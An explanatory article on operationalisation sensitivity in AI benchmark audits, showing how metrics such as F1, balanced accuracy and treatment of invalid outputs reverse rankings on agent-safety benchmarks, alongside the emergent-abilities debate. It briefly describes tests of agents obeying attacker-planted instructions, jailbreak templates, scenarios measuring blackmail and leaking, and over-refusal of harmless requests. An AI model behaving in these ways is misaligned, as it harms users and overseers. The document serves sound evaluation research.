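# Operationalisation sensitivity: how the choice of metric and the origin of the data change what AI benchmark audits conclude

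## What does it mean for an audit's conclusion to depend on how things were measured?

Researchers compare AI models mainly with benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. A benchmark audit is a study that tests what those scores support, usually by comparing them across many models. The auditor also has to choose how to measure things, and that choice can decide the result. On R-Judge, a safety benchmark, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that a program that always answers "unsafe" beats five of 21 real models on the benchmark's official score, while another standard score rates the same program as equal to random guessing.

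A construct is a property, such as safety or reasoning ability, that evaluators want to measure but cannot observe directly. An operationalisation is the set of tasks, the scoring rule and the procedure that turn a construct into a number. It includes the metric, which is the formula that condenses scored answers into a single figure, such as accuracy (the share of correct answers). Operationalisation sensitivity is the degree to which a conclusion changes when one defensible operationalisation or data source replaces another. A choice is defensible if a competent auditor could justify it from the definition of the construct before seeing the results. This requirement excludes absurd scoring rules, which can overturn any result, because such a reversal is uninformative.

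Data provenance is the origin of a score or test item, including who produced it, when, from which release and with which settings. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites research showing that this history is often hard to recover. The model panel is the set of models on which an auditor computes the results. Wang and colleagues used a panel of up to 22 models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

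### From a dataset to a score

People often speak of a benchmark score as if it belonged to the model, like a weight or a height. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, instead write the score S of a model m as a chain of functions, each working on the output of the one inside it:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Read from the inside out, the letters stand for five stages, and somebody makes choices at each.

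- D is the dataset. Its makers choose which questions to include and which answers count as correct.
- P is the prompt: the wording of the instructions, any worked examples, and the format in which the model must answer.
- I is inference, the step at which the model produces text. The evaluator sets how much randomness to allow, how long the output may be and what makes it stop.
- E is extraction and scoring. Somebody must decide how to find the answer within the text, whether a partly right answer earns credit, whether a fixed rule or another language model does the grading, and what to do with an answer that the grader cannot read.
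- A is aggregation, the rule that combines marks on single questions and tasks into one figure.

Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right and two wrong, and the grading program cannot read its other two answers. The same ten answers give an accuracy of 75% if the evaluator leaves out the unreadable ones and 60% if the evaluator counts them as wrong.

The formula describes only one score for one model. An auditor also chooses which benchmarks stand for "safety", which stand for "capability", which models to include and which statistic to compute. The conclusion depends on these choices as well as all those inside S.

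### A new score, a new order, a new conclusion

Changing how something is measured can change a model's score, the order of the models, or the audit's conclusion. People tend to confuse these effects. In an invented example, five models, V to Z, each have a capability score and four versions of a safety score. The "strict" version is the percentage of harmful requests that the model fully refuses. "Partial credit" gives some credit for a half-refusal, "severity-weighted" counts the most dangerous requests more heavily, and "two-sided" averages the strict score with the percentage of harmless requests that the model answers.

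| Model | Capability | Strict | Partial credit | Severity-weighted | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 90 | 75 | 85 | 80 | 60 |
| W | 80 | 78 | 88 | 74 | 71 |
| X | 70 | 66 | 77 | 60 | 64 |
| Y | 60 | 58 | 70 | 65 | 55 |
| Z | 50 | 49 | 62 | 52 | 69 |

The auditor wants to know whether safety scores simply follow capability. The usual tool is Spearman correlation, written ρ, which measures how closely two scores agree in ranking the same models, on a scale from −1 to +1. The auditor replaces each score with its rank, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and sums the squared differences. When no models tie, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models. Under the strict rule, V and W swap places between the capability and safety rankings and the other three models keep theirs, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The auditor concludes that safety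 follows capability closely.

Switching from strict scoring to partial credit raises every score by 10 to 13 points but doesn't change the models' order. Switching from strict to severity-weighted scoring changes the rank of four of the five models, but ρ is still 0.9 and the conclusion stays the same. Only the two-sided score changes the conclusion. The rank differences become 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 20, which makes ρ exactly 0.

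A conclusion can change even when some of the other effects are absent. If the auditor had asked whether any model reaches 80%, the answer would be no under strict scoring and yes under partial credit, but the order of the models would not change. Sensitivity is a property of a particular conclusion, so an auditor has to state that conclusion before anyone can test how sensitive it is.

Five models are also very few. If the two orders were unrelated, one random ordering in 24 would still reach a ρ of 0.9 or more. Values that high do occur on real data. *BenchScope* (2026) reports 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro, two widely used capability benchmarks, so they rank models almost identically.

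Wang and colleagues report a real case in which scores and rankings changed but the audit's conclusions did not. The InjecAgent benchmark tests whether an AI agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave usable output on only 116 of 300 items. Its robustness is 31.9% on those items alone, 12.3% if every unusable output counts as a successful attack, and 73.7% if every one counts as safe. Under the last rule it overtakes Gemini-2.5-Flash, which leads it by 39 points on usable output alone. Still, none of the audit's qualitative conclusions about how InjecAgent relates to outside tests changed.

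That is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of those conclusions were "no clear association detected", which can hold even when the estimate changes considerably. For example, after adjustment for capability, the correlation between InjecAgent and success at ordinary tasks ranged from +0.09 to +0.30 depending on how unusable output was treated. That whole range is well below about 0.62, the smallest correlation that a panel of 18 models could reliably detect.

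### Many benchmarks at once

Spearman correlation compares two scores at a time. For a larger table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, auditors often use principal component analysis (PCA). PCA puts all columns on a common scale, then finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, called the first component. The share of variance it explains measures how much of the variation in the table a single line from low to high can capture. A benchmark's loading measures how strongly, and in which direction, its scores move with the component. If two benchmarks have large loadings of opposite sign, a high score on one moves a model up the component and a high score on the other moves it down.

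In the cybersecurity audit, the first component explains 95.25% of the variance across 23 tasks and ten models, so the tasks mostly separate strong models from weak ones. Models of similar strength can still change rank order from task to task.

PCA produces a first component from any table, even one of random numbers, so an auditor needs to compare that component with the one obtained after shuffling the values within each column. Wang and colleagues did this for three safety scores and two capability scores on 18 models. The first component explained 48.7% of the variance in the raw scores and 40.8% in their ranks. With ranks, no component stood out from shuffled data, so they declined to claim a common underlying factor.

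The origin of the data also affected the result. Wang and colleagues had planned to trust their capability measure only if MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had a loading of at least 0.6. The loading was 0.42 with the scores that the models' providers had published, but 0.74 when Wang and colleagues ran the capability tests themselves, in the same way for every model.

### What a score is evidence of

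Construct validity is the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the construct it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as intelligence or honesty directly. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different methods of measuring the same trait should agree, and of discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different traits should not agree too closely.

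A classic failure is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its subtests on memory for faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated more highly with the matching subtest of an ordinary mental-alertness test, at 0.31 to 0.48. There was therefore only weak evidence that the test measured something distinct from mental alertness. A safety benchmark that correlated more highly with capability tests than with other safety benchmarks would have the same problem.

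*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) applies the same checks to language models. Under these checks, reasoning scores should correlate with scores for related abilities, such as working memory, but not with scores for distinct ones, such as social intelligence. This assumes a theory of which abilities belong together, and such a theory is much less settled for language models than for people.

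Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, named two ways in which a measure can fail to match its construct. It may be too narrow and miss part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or it may also measure something else (construct-irrelevant variance), as when a history exam penalises slow readers. Messick held that both occur in every assessment. If so, no operationalisation matches its construct exactly, and an auditor should expect reasonable alternatives to give somewhat different results.

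Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that evaluators validate a proposed interpretation and use of test scores, and that neither the test nor the scores are valid in themselves. An R-Judge score might help a developer who needs a model to screen transcripts but mislead one who needs a model to act as an agent. Wang and colleagues follow Kane by auditing only one use, in which a developer chooses among models by a single safety number. They stress that disagreement between benchmarks does not make any of them invalid.

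### Why two measurements disagree

Two benchmarks can measure different things under one name. R-Judge and AgentHarm are both agent-safety benchmarks, but R-Judge tests how well a model judges transcripts, whereas AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task a model completes when it acts as an agent. A model can therefore do well on one and badly on the other. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference, so the auditor should report them under separate names.

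In other cases, both benchmarks are meant to measure the same construct, and both do so slightly imperfectly, in Messick's sense. One test of mathematical reasoning might use long word problems, which also require careful reading. Another might require a rigid answer format, which some models struggle with for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Using both makes sense here because their faults differ, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either score alone.

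Errors should not be counted as operationalisation sensitivity, because nobody would defend a mistaken setting after noticing its effect. Berriche and colleagues traced a score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 to an output limit of five tokens (word fragments). This was below the minimum that the service accepts, so every request failed. With a limit of 16, the model scored 81.4%.

These effects are different from sampling noise, which comes from the chance selection of questions for a test. A model that would get 70% of all possible questions right will score within about nine points of that on 95% of 100-question tests, and within about one point on 95% of 10,000-question tests. Adding questions reduces this noise but doesn't fix a narrow construct or a faulty grader.

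Wang and colleagues checked whether noise could explain why their benchmarks ranked models differently. They split each benchmark's items into random halves 50 times and compared the models' scores on the two halves. The average correlation between halves was 0.93 or higher for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, so the choice of items is unlikely to explain why these benchmarks disagree. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is evidence of reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, but validity requires agreement between very different ones. The check also doesn't measure variation between runs, because Wang and colleagues ran each model on each benchmark only once.

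Whether two metrics measure different constructs or measure one construct imperfectly depends on how the auditor defines the construct. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power". AI benchmarks often lack a settled definition. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. About two benchmarks in five therefore had a stated and widely agreed definition. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

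The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and for most papers it relies on one main reviewer's reading. Two reviewers coded the same 46 papers with moderate agreement, 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts differ on what counts as "contested", so the 47.8% is a rough figure. Still, unless it is far too high, most benchmarks in the sample lack an agreed definition that an auditor could use to tell a rival measure of safety from a measure of something else.

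## How can a different metric reverse the verdict on the same answers?

Two auditors can agree on what a benchmark is for and have identical records of every model's answers, yet rank the models differently because they score the answers with different formulas. The agent-safety audit by Wang and colleagues gives a detailed example. They ran four benchmarks, each with its official code and scorer, on up to 22 models from nine developers. Six are from OpenAI, three each from Meta, Qwen and Mistral, two each from DeepSeek and Amazon, and one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere.

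| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Items used | What decides the score | Models with a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Label records of agents' actions safe or unsafe | 571 | Labels written by human annotators | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Use tools without obeying instructions planted by an attacker | 300 | Fixed rules | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Respond to requests for harmful tasks with several steps | 44 | A language model, GPT-4o-mini | 19 |
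| AgentDojo | Do office tasks without obeying planted instructions | 100 | The final state of a simulated environment | 5 |

Eighteen models have scores on all of R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Five models are too few to say much about AgentDojo.

The audit also compares the safety scores with outside measures. Two of them, MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), test knowledge. A third is success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. To measure misalignment, Wang and colleagues gave each model 100 decisions in fictional scenarios and counted how often it avoided blackmail or leaking information. To test jailbreaks, they put 50 forbidden requests into three published templates designed to defeat refusals. They planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they treat every analysis as exploratory.

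### Four outcomes, several formulas

On R-Judge the thing to detect is an unsafe record. Each answer therefore falls into one of four cells, which together make up a confusion matrix. A true positive (TP) is an unsafe record that the model calls unsafe, and a false negative (FN) is an unsafe record that it calls safe. A true negative (TN) is a safe record that it calls safe, and a false positive (FP) is a safe record that it calls unsafe. The common metrics combine these counts in different ways:

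- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unsafe records that the model catches.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of safe records that the model leaves alone.
- Balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 leaves out true negatives, so correctly recognising a safe record helps a model's score only by avoiding a false positive.

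A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, the share of records in the benchmark that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). In the version of R-Judge that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of 571 records are unsafe, which gives a π of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.690. The five real models that the program beats have F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them can distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

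The example below has 100 records, 53 of them unsafe. The cautious model rarely raises a false alarm but misses almost half of the unsafe records.

| | Always "unsafe" | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 53 | 28 |
| False negatives | 0 | 25 |
| True negatives | 0 | 45 |
| False positives | 47 | 2 |
| Precision | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Specificity | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| F1 | 0.693 | 0.675 |
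| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.74 |

F1 puts the constant answer slightly ahead. Balanced accuracy puts the cautious model far ahead, and so does plain accuracy, at 73% against 53%.

F1 suits search problems, where irrelevant items are so numerous that correctly ignoring them takes little skill. If only 1% of records were unsafe, the constant answer would get an F1 of 0.02, and the cautious model, with the same recall and specificity as before, would win with 0.18. R-Judge aimed to balance safe and unsafe records for fairness, and that balance lets a constant answer do so well.

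*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) ranked 11 models by F1 and compared them with random guessing, which scores 51.32%. A program that answers "unsafe" with probability q, without reading the record, has an F1 of 2πq / (π + q), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. A coin flip (q = 0.5) gives 51.3%, but F1 rises with q, so such a program scores highest by answering "unsafe" every time. Four of the 11 models beat the coin flip, and comparing them only with that baseline makes it hard to notice that just one, GPT-4o at 74.45%, beats the constant answer.

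Yuan and colleagues also report recall and specificity, so readers can calculate balanced accuracy from their results. On the 414 records that involve planted instructions, Llama-2-7b has an F1 of 63.0% and Mistral-7B-v0.2 only 24.8%. Balanced accuracy reverses their order, at 49.5% and 53.3%, though both are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The 38-point gap in F1 mostly reflects how often each model labels records unsafe, since Llama-2-7b flags more than nine in ten of the safe records too. At the top of the same list, GPT-4o leads Llama-3-8B by 6.5 points on F1 but by less than half a point on balanced accuracy.

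The newer panel has a similar pair. OpenAI's o3-mini has the highest specificity of the 21 models, 0.97, but its F1 of 0.702 is only 0.012 above that of the constant answer. Llama-3.1-8B has a specificity of 0.04, and its published scores imply an F1 of about 0.70 too. A developer who read only the F1 column would consider the two models equally good monitors, although o3-mini raises a false alarm on about 3% of negative cases and Llama-3.1-8B on about 96%.

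Specificity on its own has the opposite fault, because a program that always answers "safe" gets a perfect score. Balanced accuracy gives 0.5 to both that program and one that always answers "unsafe", which makes it a better default for R-Judge. But it penalises missing half of the unsafe records as much as flagging half of the safe ones. A developer who wants to catch rare disasters and can have people check false alarms might reasonably weight recall more heavily.

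### Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test

The choice of metric also affects an audit's conclusions about the benchmark itself. Wang and colleagues recomputed their R-Judge results under four metrics. The table gives Spearman correlations between each version of the R-Judge score and the other measures, on panels of 18 to 20 models. The last three columns are adjusted for capability.

| R-Judge metric | MMLU | GPQA | AgentHarm safety | Task success | Avoiding misalignment | Resisting jailbreaks |
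|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 | −0.29 | +0.32 | −0.29 | −0.17 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 | −0.09 | +0.19 | +0.19 | −0.20 |
| Recall | +0.40 | +0.32 | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.46 | −0.05 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.41 | −0.11 |

From the same 20 sets of answers, an auditor who used F1 would report that R-Judge scores largely follow general knowledge, while one who used specificity would report almost no connection. The contrast doesn't come from a single developer's models. When Wang and colleagues left out each developer in turn, the correlation with MMLU stayed between +0.72 and +0.82 for F1 and between +0.04 and +0.32 for specificity.

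They explain the difference by noting that F1 and balanced accuracy count the unsafe records a model catches, whereas specificity does not. That can't be the full explanation, since recall, which measures only the share of unsafe records caught, correlates with MMLU at only +0.40. Another reason is probably that a model that says "unsafe" more readily has higher recall but lower specificity. Averaging the two, as balanced accuracy does, cancels much of this effect, so the score depends more on how well the model tells safe records from unsafe ones, which more capable models seem to do better.

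The same tendency may explain why the correlation changes sign in the misalignment column. Models that do better on R-Judge by specificity also tend to avoid blackmail and leaking (+0.41), while models that do better by recall tend to avoid them less (−0.46). Neither figure is statistically significant, and with 18 models the audit had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from either. If they had computed only one, a reader could easily have taken it for a weak but meaningful hint.

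Other results held under all four metrics. R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had appeared to trade off on an early panel of seven models (correlation −0.64), but the trade-off does not reappear on 18 models under any metric. The strongest negative correlation is −0.29, under F1, which could easily arise by chance on a panel of that size. After controlling for capability, R-Judge also has no significant association with task success or jailbreak resistance under any metric. Like the earlier InjecAgent results, these are failures to find an association on a small panel, so their consistency across metrics is only weak evidence that no association exists.

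### Answers that nobody can score

All of these formulas assume that every answer fits into a cell, but often some do not. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, call an output invalid if it departs from the required format, repeats an earlier tool call, or has no real content. They define two attack success rates, one as the share of valid outputs in which the attack succeeded and the other as the share of all outputs. They prefer the first, arguing that an invalid output shows neither that the attack worked nor that the model resisted it.

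Dividing the number of successful attacks by all outputs counts each invalid output as safe, which is the best case for the model. An auditor can also take the worst case and count each invalid output as a successful attack. If r attacks fail, a succeed and u outputs are invalid, the model's robustness is (r + u) / (r + a + u) in the best case, r / (r + a + u) in the worst case and r / (r + a) among valid outputs. The best and worst cases differ by u / (r + a + u), the share of outputs that are invalid.

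This is why Llama-3.1-8B, with 184 invalid outputs in 300, can score from 12.3% to 73.7%, while Gemini-2.5-Flash, with three, can score only from 70.3% to 71.3%. Zhan and colleagues would have excluded Llama-3.1-8B from this comparison, because their main results cover only agents with more than 50% valid outputs, and only 39% of Llama's were valid.

The problem remains for models that pass such a cut-off. Among valid outputs, GPT-4.1-nano beats o3-mini by 94.0% to 87.3%. But 52 of GPT-4.1-nano's 300 outputs are invalid, while o3-mini has none. In the worst case, where every invalid output counts as a failure, GPT-4.1-nano drops to 77.7% and o3-mini stays at 87.3%.

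In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the share of valid outputs rises with model capability, with a correlation of +0.55, so leaving out invalid outputs affects some models more than others. Counting invalid outputs as safe tends to favour weak models, which can look robust because they are not capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions. AgentHarm similarly gives a model that tries to do something harmful and fails the same credit for safety as one that refuses.

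The right rule for counting invalid outputs depends on what happens to them in use. If the surrounding software stops, no harm follows, but the user gets no help. If the software asks the model to try again, the rate among valid outputs is probably the better guide to the eventual risk. An auditor who doesn't know which will happen can report the best and worst cases as a range.

An audit can also treat invalid output differently from one benchmark to another. Wang and colleagues required at least 90% valid output on R-Judge and dropped Qwen3-32B, which produced 79%. On InjecAgent, they kept every model and excluded the invalid items. Both rules are defensible, but they produce different panels of models.

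### Sudden jumps in ability

The best-known dispute over metrics in AI concerns emergent abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used this term for abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. Scores for such abilities stay near zero across several model sizes and then rise sharply. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

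Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that an answer of k tokens earns a point only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent, the model scores p^k. A steady improvement in p then produces a score that barely moves at first and later climbs steeply. With answers of five digits, one token each:

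| Chance of getting each digit right (p) | Expected number of wrong digits | Chance of a fully correct answer (p^5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

Each step removes exactly one expected error, but the all-or-nothing score rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42. A small test set exaggerates the effect. A model with a true score of 0.2% would score zero on almost four in five tests of 100 questions, and would seem to lack the ability entirely.

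To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues had four sizes of GPT-3 do two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and scored the same answers with two metrics. As model size increased, accuracy jumped on the longer answers, while token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics: exact match with a target text, and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the model ranks the right option highest. For the LaMDA models, the jumps they examined disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

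They acknowledge that treating tokens as independent is a simplification. They also say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their argument covers only some of the cases reported by then.

One reply is that the smooth metric measures the wrong thing. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is arbitrary and of little use. Edit distance is an especially odd measure of arithmetic because an answer of 1,384 instead of 9,384 has only one wrong digit but is off by 8,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that edit distance is only weakly related to exact match on a word-unscrambling task, so forecasting one does little to help predict the other.

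Wei granted that a smooth metric would be valuable if it could predict when the all-or-nothing score would rise, but he had seen no good evidence that it could. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the sceptics, helps to explain why this is difficult for multiple-choice tests. It found that a forecaster must predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as that of the right one. If the right option goes from 30% to 35% while one wrong option goes from 25% to 40%, the model now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right option a higher probability than before.

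In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps in performance that still appear under a smooth metric. They trained models of several sizes and compared their scores with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The probability of the correct option began to rise at the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but only to 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability, so Du and colleagues count that improvement as no better than guessing.

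More recent experiments suggest that a jump can be real in a single model even if improvement across many models is gradual. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not. The groups remained visible when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. As models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. The most common result at each size therefore jumped, while the average across all runs climbed more smoothly. Even with the same metric, whether the ability seems to emerge suddenly depends on which of these two summary statistics is used.

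Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used tasks with one-token answers, so k is 1 and the compounding in p^k cannot produce a jump. Even so, the probability a model gave the right token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. When the researchers copied the later checkpoint's attention patterns (which govern how much the model draws on each earlier token) into the earlier one, they recovered most of the gain. This is strong evidence that something changed abruptly inside the model. But these models had at most 410 million parameters, and the jumps occurred during training, whereas the original dispute was about differences between finished models of different sizes.

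Researchers also have to choose a rule for what counts as a jump. On BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues used an emergence score that divides the range of results by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

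The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all of them. All-or-nothing scoring is appropriate when an auditor wants to know when a model will be able to finish a task, such as a cyberattack in which the early steps are useless without the last. But it is poor evidence that a model's underlying ability changed suddenly. Supporting that claim requires a continuous metric and preferably several training runs.

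### One name, several formulas

In all of these cases, readers can see that the metric has changed because its name changes too. But different calculations can also share a name. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026, recorded how each defines its metrics, and found this problem with many familiar names.

F1 can be calculated in more than one way. The GuardEval benchmark uses macro F1, which computes F1 separately for each class and averages the results. In the example of 100 records, the program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.693 for the unsafe class and 0 for the safe class, so its macro F1 is 0.35. The cautious model gets 0.72. An auditor could report either macro F1 or F1 for the unsafe class alone as "F1", but only the second ranks the program above the model. MiniCheck, another benchmark in the catalogue, computes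 F1 over single factual claims, so it also differs in what it counts.

The meaning of "safety score" varies even more. In NESSiE it is the share of cases in which a model withholds forbidden information. In CASTLE it gives equal weight to several aspects of safety for a particular user, and in MedSafetyBench it is a weighted score for medical safety. A high refusal rate is good in SafetyPrompts, which counts refusals of harmful requests, but bad in OR-Bench, which counts refusals of harmless ones. Some attack success rates count every successful attack, while others count repeated uses of one strategy only once or grade the harm by severity.

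Solanke has not counted how often such clashes occur across the catalogue, so the examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The catalogue also contains the reverse case, in which differently named metrics come from almost the same procedure. NESSiE has three metrics, all computed by matching keywords in the same pairs of cases. The safety metric gives credit for withholding what is forbidden, the second for providing what is allowed, and the joint metric only for doing both within a pair. A model that refuses everything scores 100% for safety and 0% on the joint metric. A model that scores 80% on each of the separate metrics could score anywhere from 60% to 80% on the joint metric, depending on how many of its failures fall in the same pairs.

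## Do benchmarks that claim to measure safety agree with one another?

Two metrics can give different results on the same set of answers, as F1 and balanced accuracy do on R-Judge. Results from separate safety benchmarks can differ even more, because the benchmarks test different behaviour and define "safe" differently. A developer who reports one benchmark's result as "the safety score" assumes that another benchmark would rank the models in roughly the same order.

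### How safety becomes a score

Between them, benchmarks that claim to measure safety test at least five kinds of behaviour. For each kind, it is easy to imagine a useless model that would score well.

| What counts as safe | Example | A useless model that would score well |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | HarmBench | One that refuses everything |
| Answering harmless requests that look harmful | OR-Bench's harmless prompts | One that refuses nothing |
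| Ignoring instructions planted by an attacker | InjecAgent | One that ignores everything it reads |
| Recognising danger in a record | R-Judge | One that calls every record unsafe |
| Not completing harmful tasks | AgentHarm | One that fails at every task |

A developer therefore needs one score for refusing harmful requests and another for answering harmless ones, but most agent-safety benchmarks measure only one of the two. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour. Of these, 24 report safety alone, 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them, and one measures refusal of harmless requests.

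### When failure counts as safety

The scoring rule in *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is reasonable, but it can make an incompetent model look safe. The benchmark has 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, each requiring two to eight simulated tools. In one task, the model has to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. A program checks whether the model used all the necessary tools, used them in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model then checks whether the email requests the passport. A model that meets two of these four criteria gets a harm score of 0.5.

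*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that AgentHarm also flags a run as a refusal if the model refuses at any point, even after using several tools. But this flag is a secondary measure and does not enter the harm score. Wang and colleagues calculated a safety score from AgentHarm as one minus the average harm score, so a failed attempt counts as safe.

If every refused task scores zero, the average harm score is H = (1 − r) × h, where r is the share of tasks the model refuses and h is its average harm score on the rest. Suppose model P refuses 60% of harmful tasks and completes the others perfectly, while model Q refuses none but meets only 40% of the criteria. Both have a harm score of 0.4 and a safety score of 0.6. However, only P has a safeguard, which works more than half the time, and a more capable version of Q would be more dangerous. Li and colleagues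 call this effect "security by incompetence".

The rule made sense for Andriushchenko and colleagues' purpose, which was to compare jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks stop a model from refusing but also leave it unable to do much, so counting refusals alone would overrate them. The rule is a problem only when someone uses the score to rank models by safety.

The benchmark also includes a harmless version of each task to show what a model can do when it has no reason to refuse. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) combines the scores on the two versions into a helpfulness-safety score, the harmonic mean of the score on harmless tasks (B) and one minus the harm score (H): HS = 2B(1 − H) / (B + 1 − H). If model P completes every harmless task and model Q again meets 40% of the criteria, P gets 0.75 and Q gets 0.48.

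Wang and colleagues had a Gemini model judge refusals in the saved transcripts, and the refusal rate correlated with AgentHarm safety at 0.69 across 19 models. Refusal therefore accounts for much of the AgentHarm ranking, but some models may also score as safe because they try the task and fail. The highest safety score, 0.89, belongs to Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 30.4% on GPQA, a four-option test on which guessing would get 25%. The safety score alone cannot show how often that model refused and how often it failed.

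### What agreement should look like

An auditor can use Campbell and Fiske's two requirements, convergent and discriminant validity, to test whether several scores measure the same property. The scores should agree with one another more than with scores for anything else. The auditor also has to check for method effects, in which two measures agree because they share a format. For example, models that are good at multiple choice might score well on two multiple-choice tests even if the subjects are unrelated.

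Existing AI benchmarks do not measure every property with every method, as an ideal study would, and no validated safety test exists to serve as a reference. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, therefore compared groups of benchmarks. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, using at most 1,000 questions from each. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers say they measure, which gave four capability concepts and seven safety concepts: refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias.

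Desai and colleagues excluded eight of the 56 benchmarks from their analysis. Four were saturated, meaning that the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. On the other four, three models ranked in a different order than in HELM, an earlier large evaluation project, mainly because models gave answers in a format the scorer could not read. One of these was bAbI, whose instructions demanded one-word answers, although 52 questions needed two words. Forty-seven of the models got none of those 52 right.

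On the remaining 48, safety benchmarks with the same label agreed with one another much less than capability benchmarks did, and their average correlation within a concept was 0.29 lower. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The gap between safety and capability was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for newer ones, so old, weak models do not explain it.

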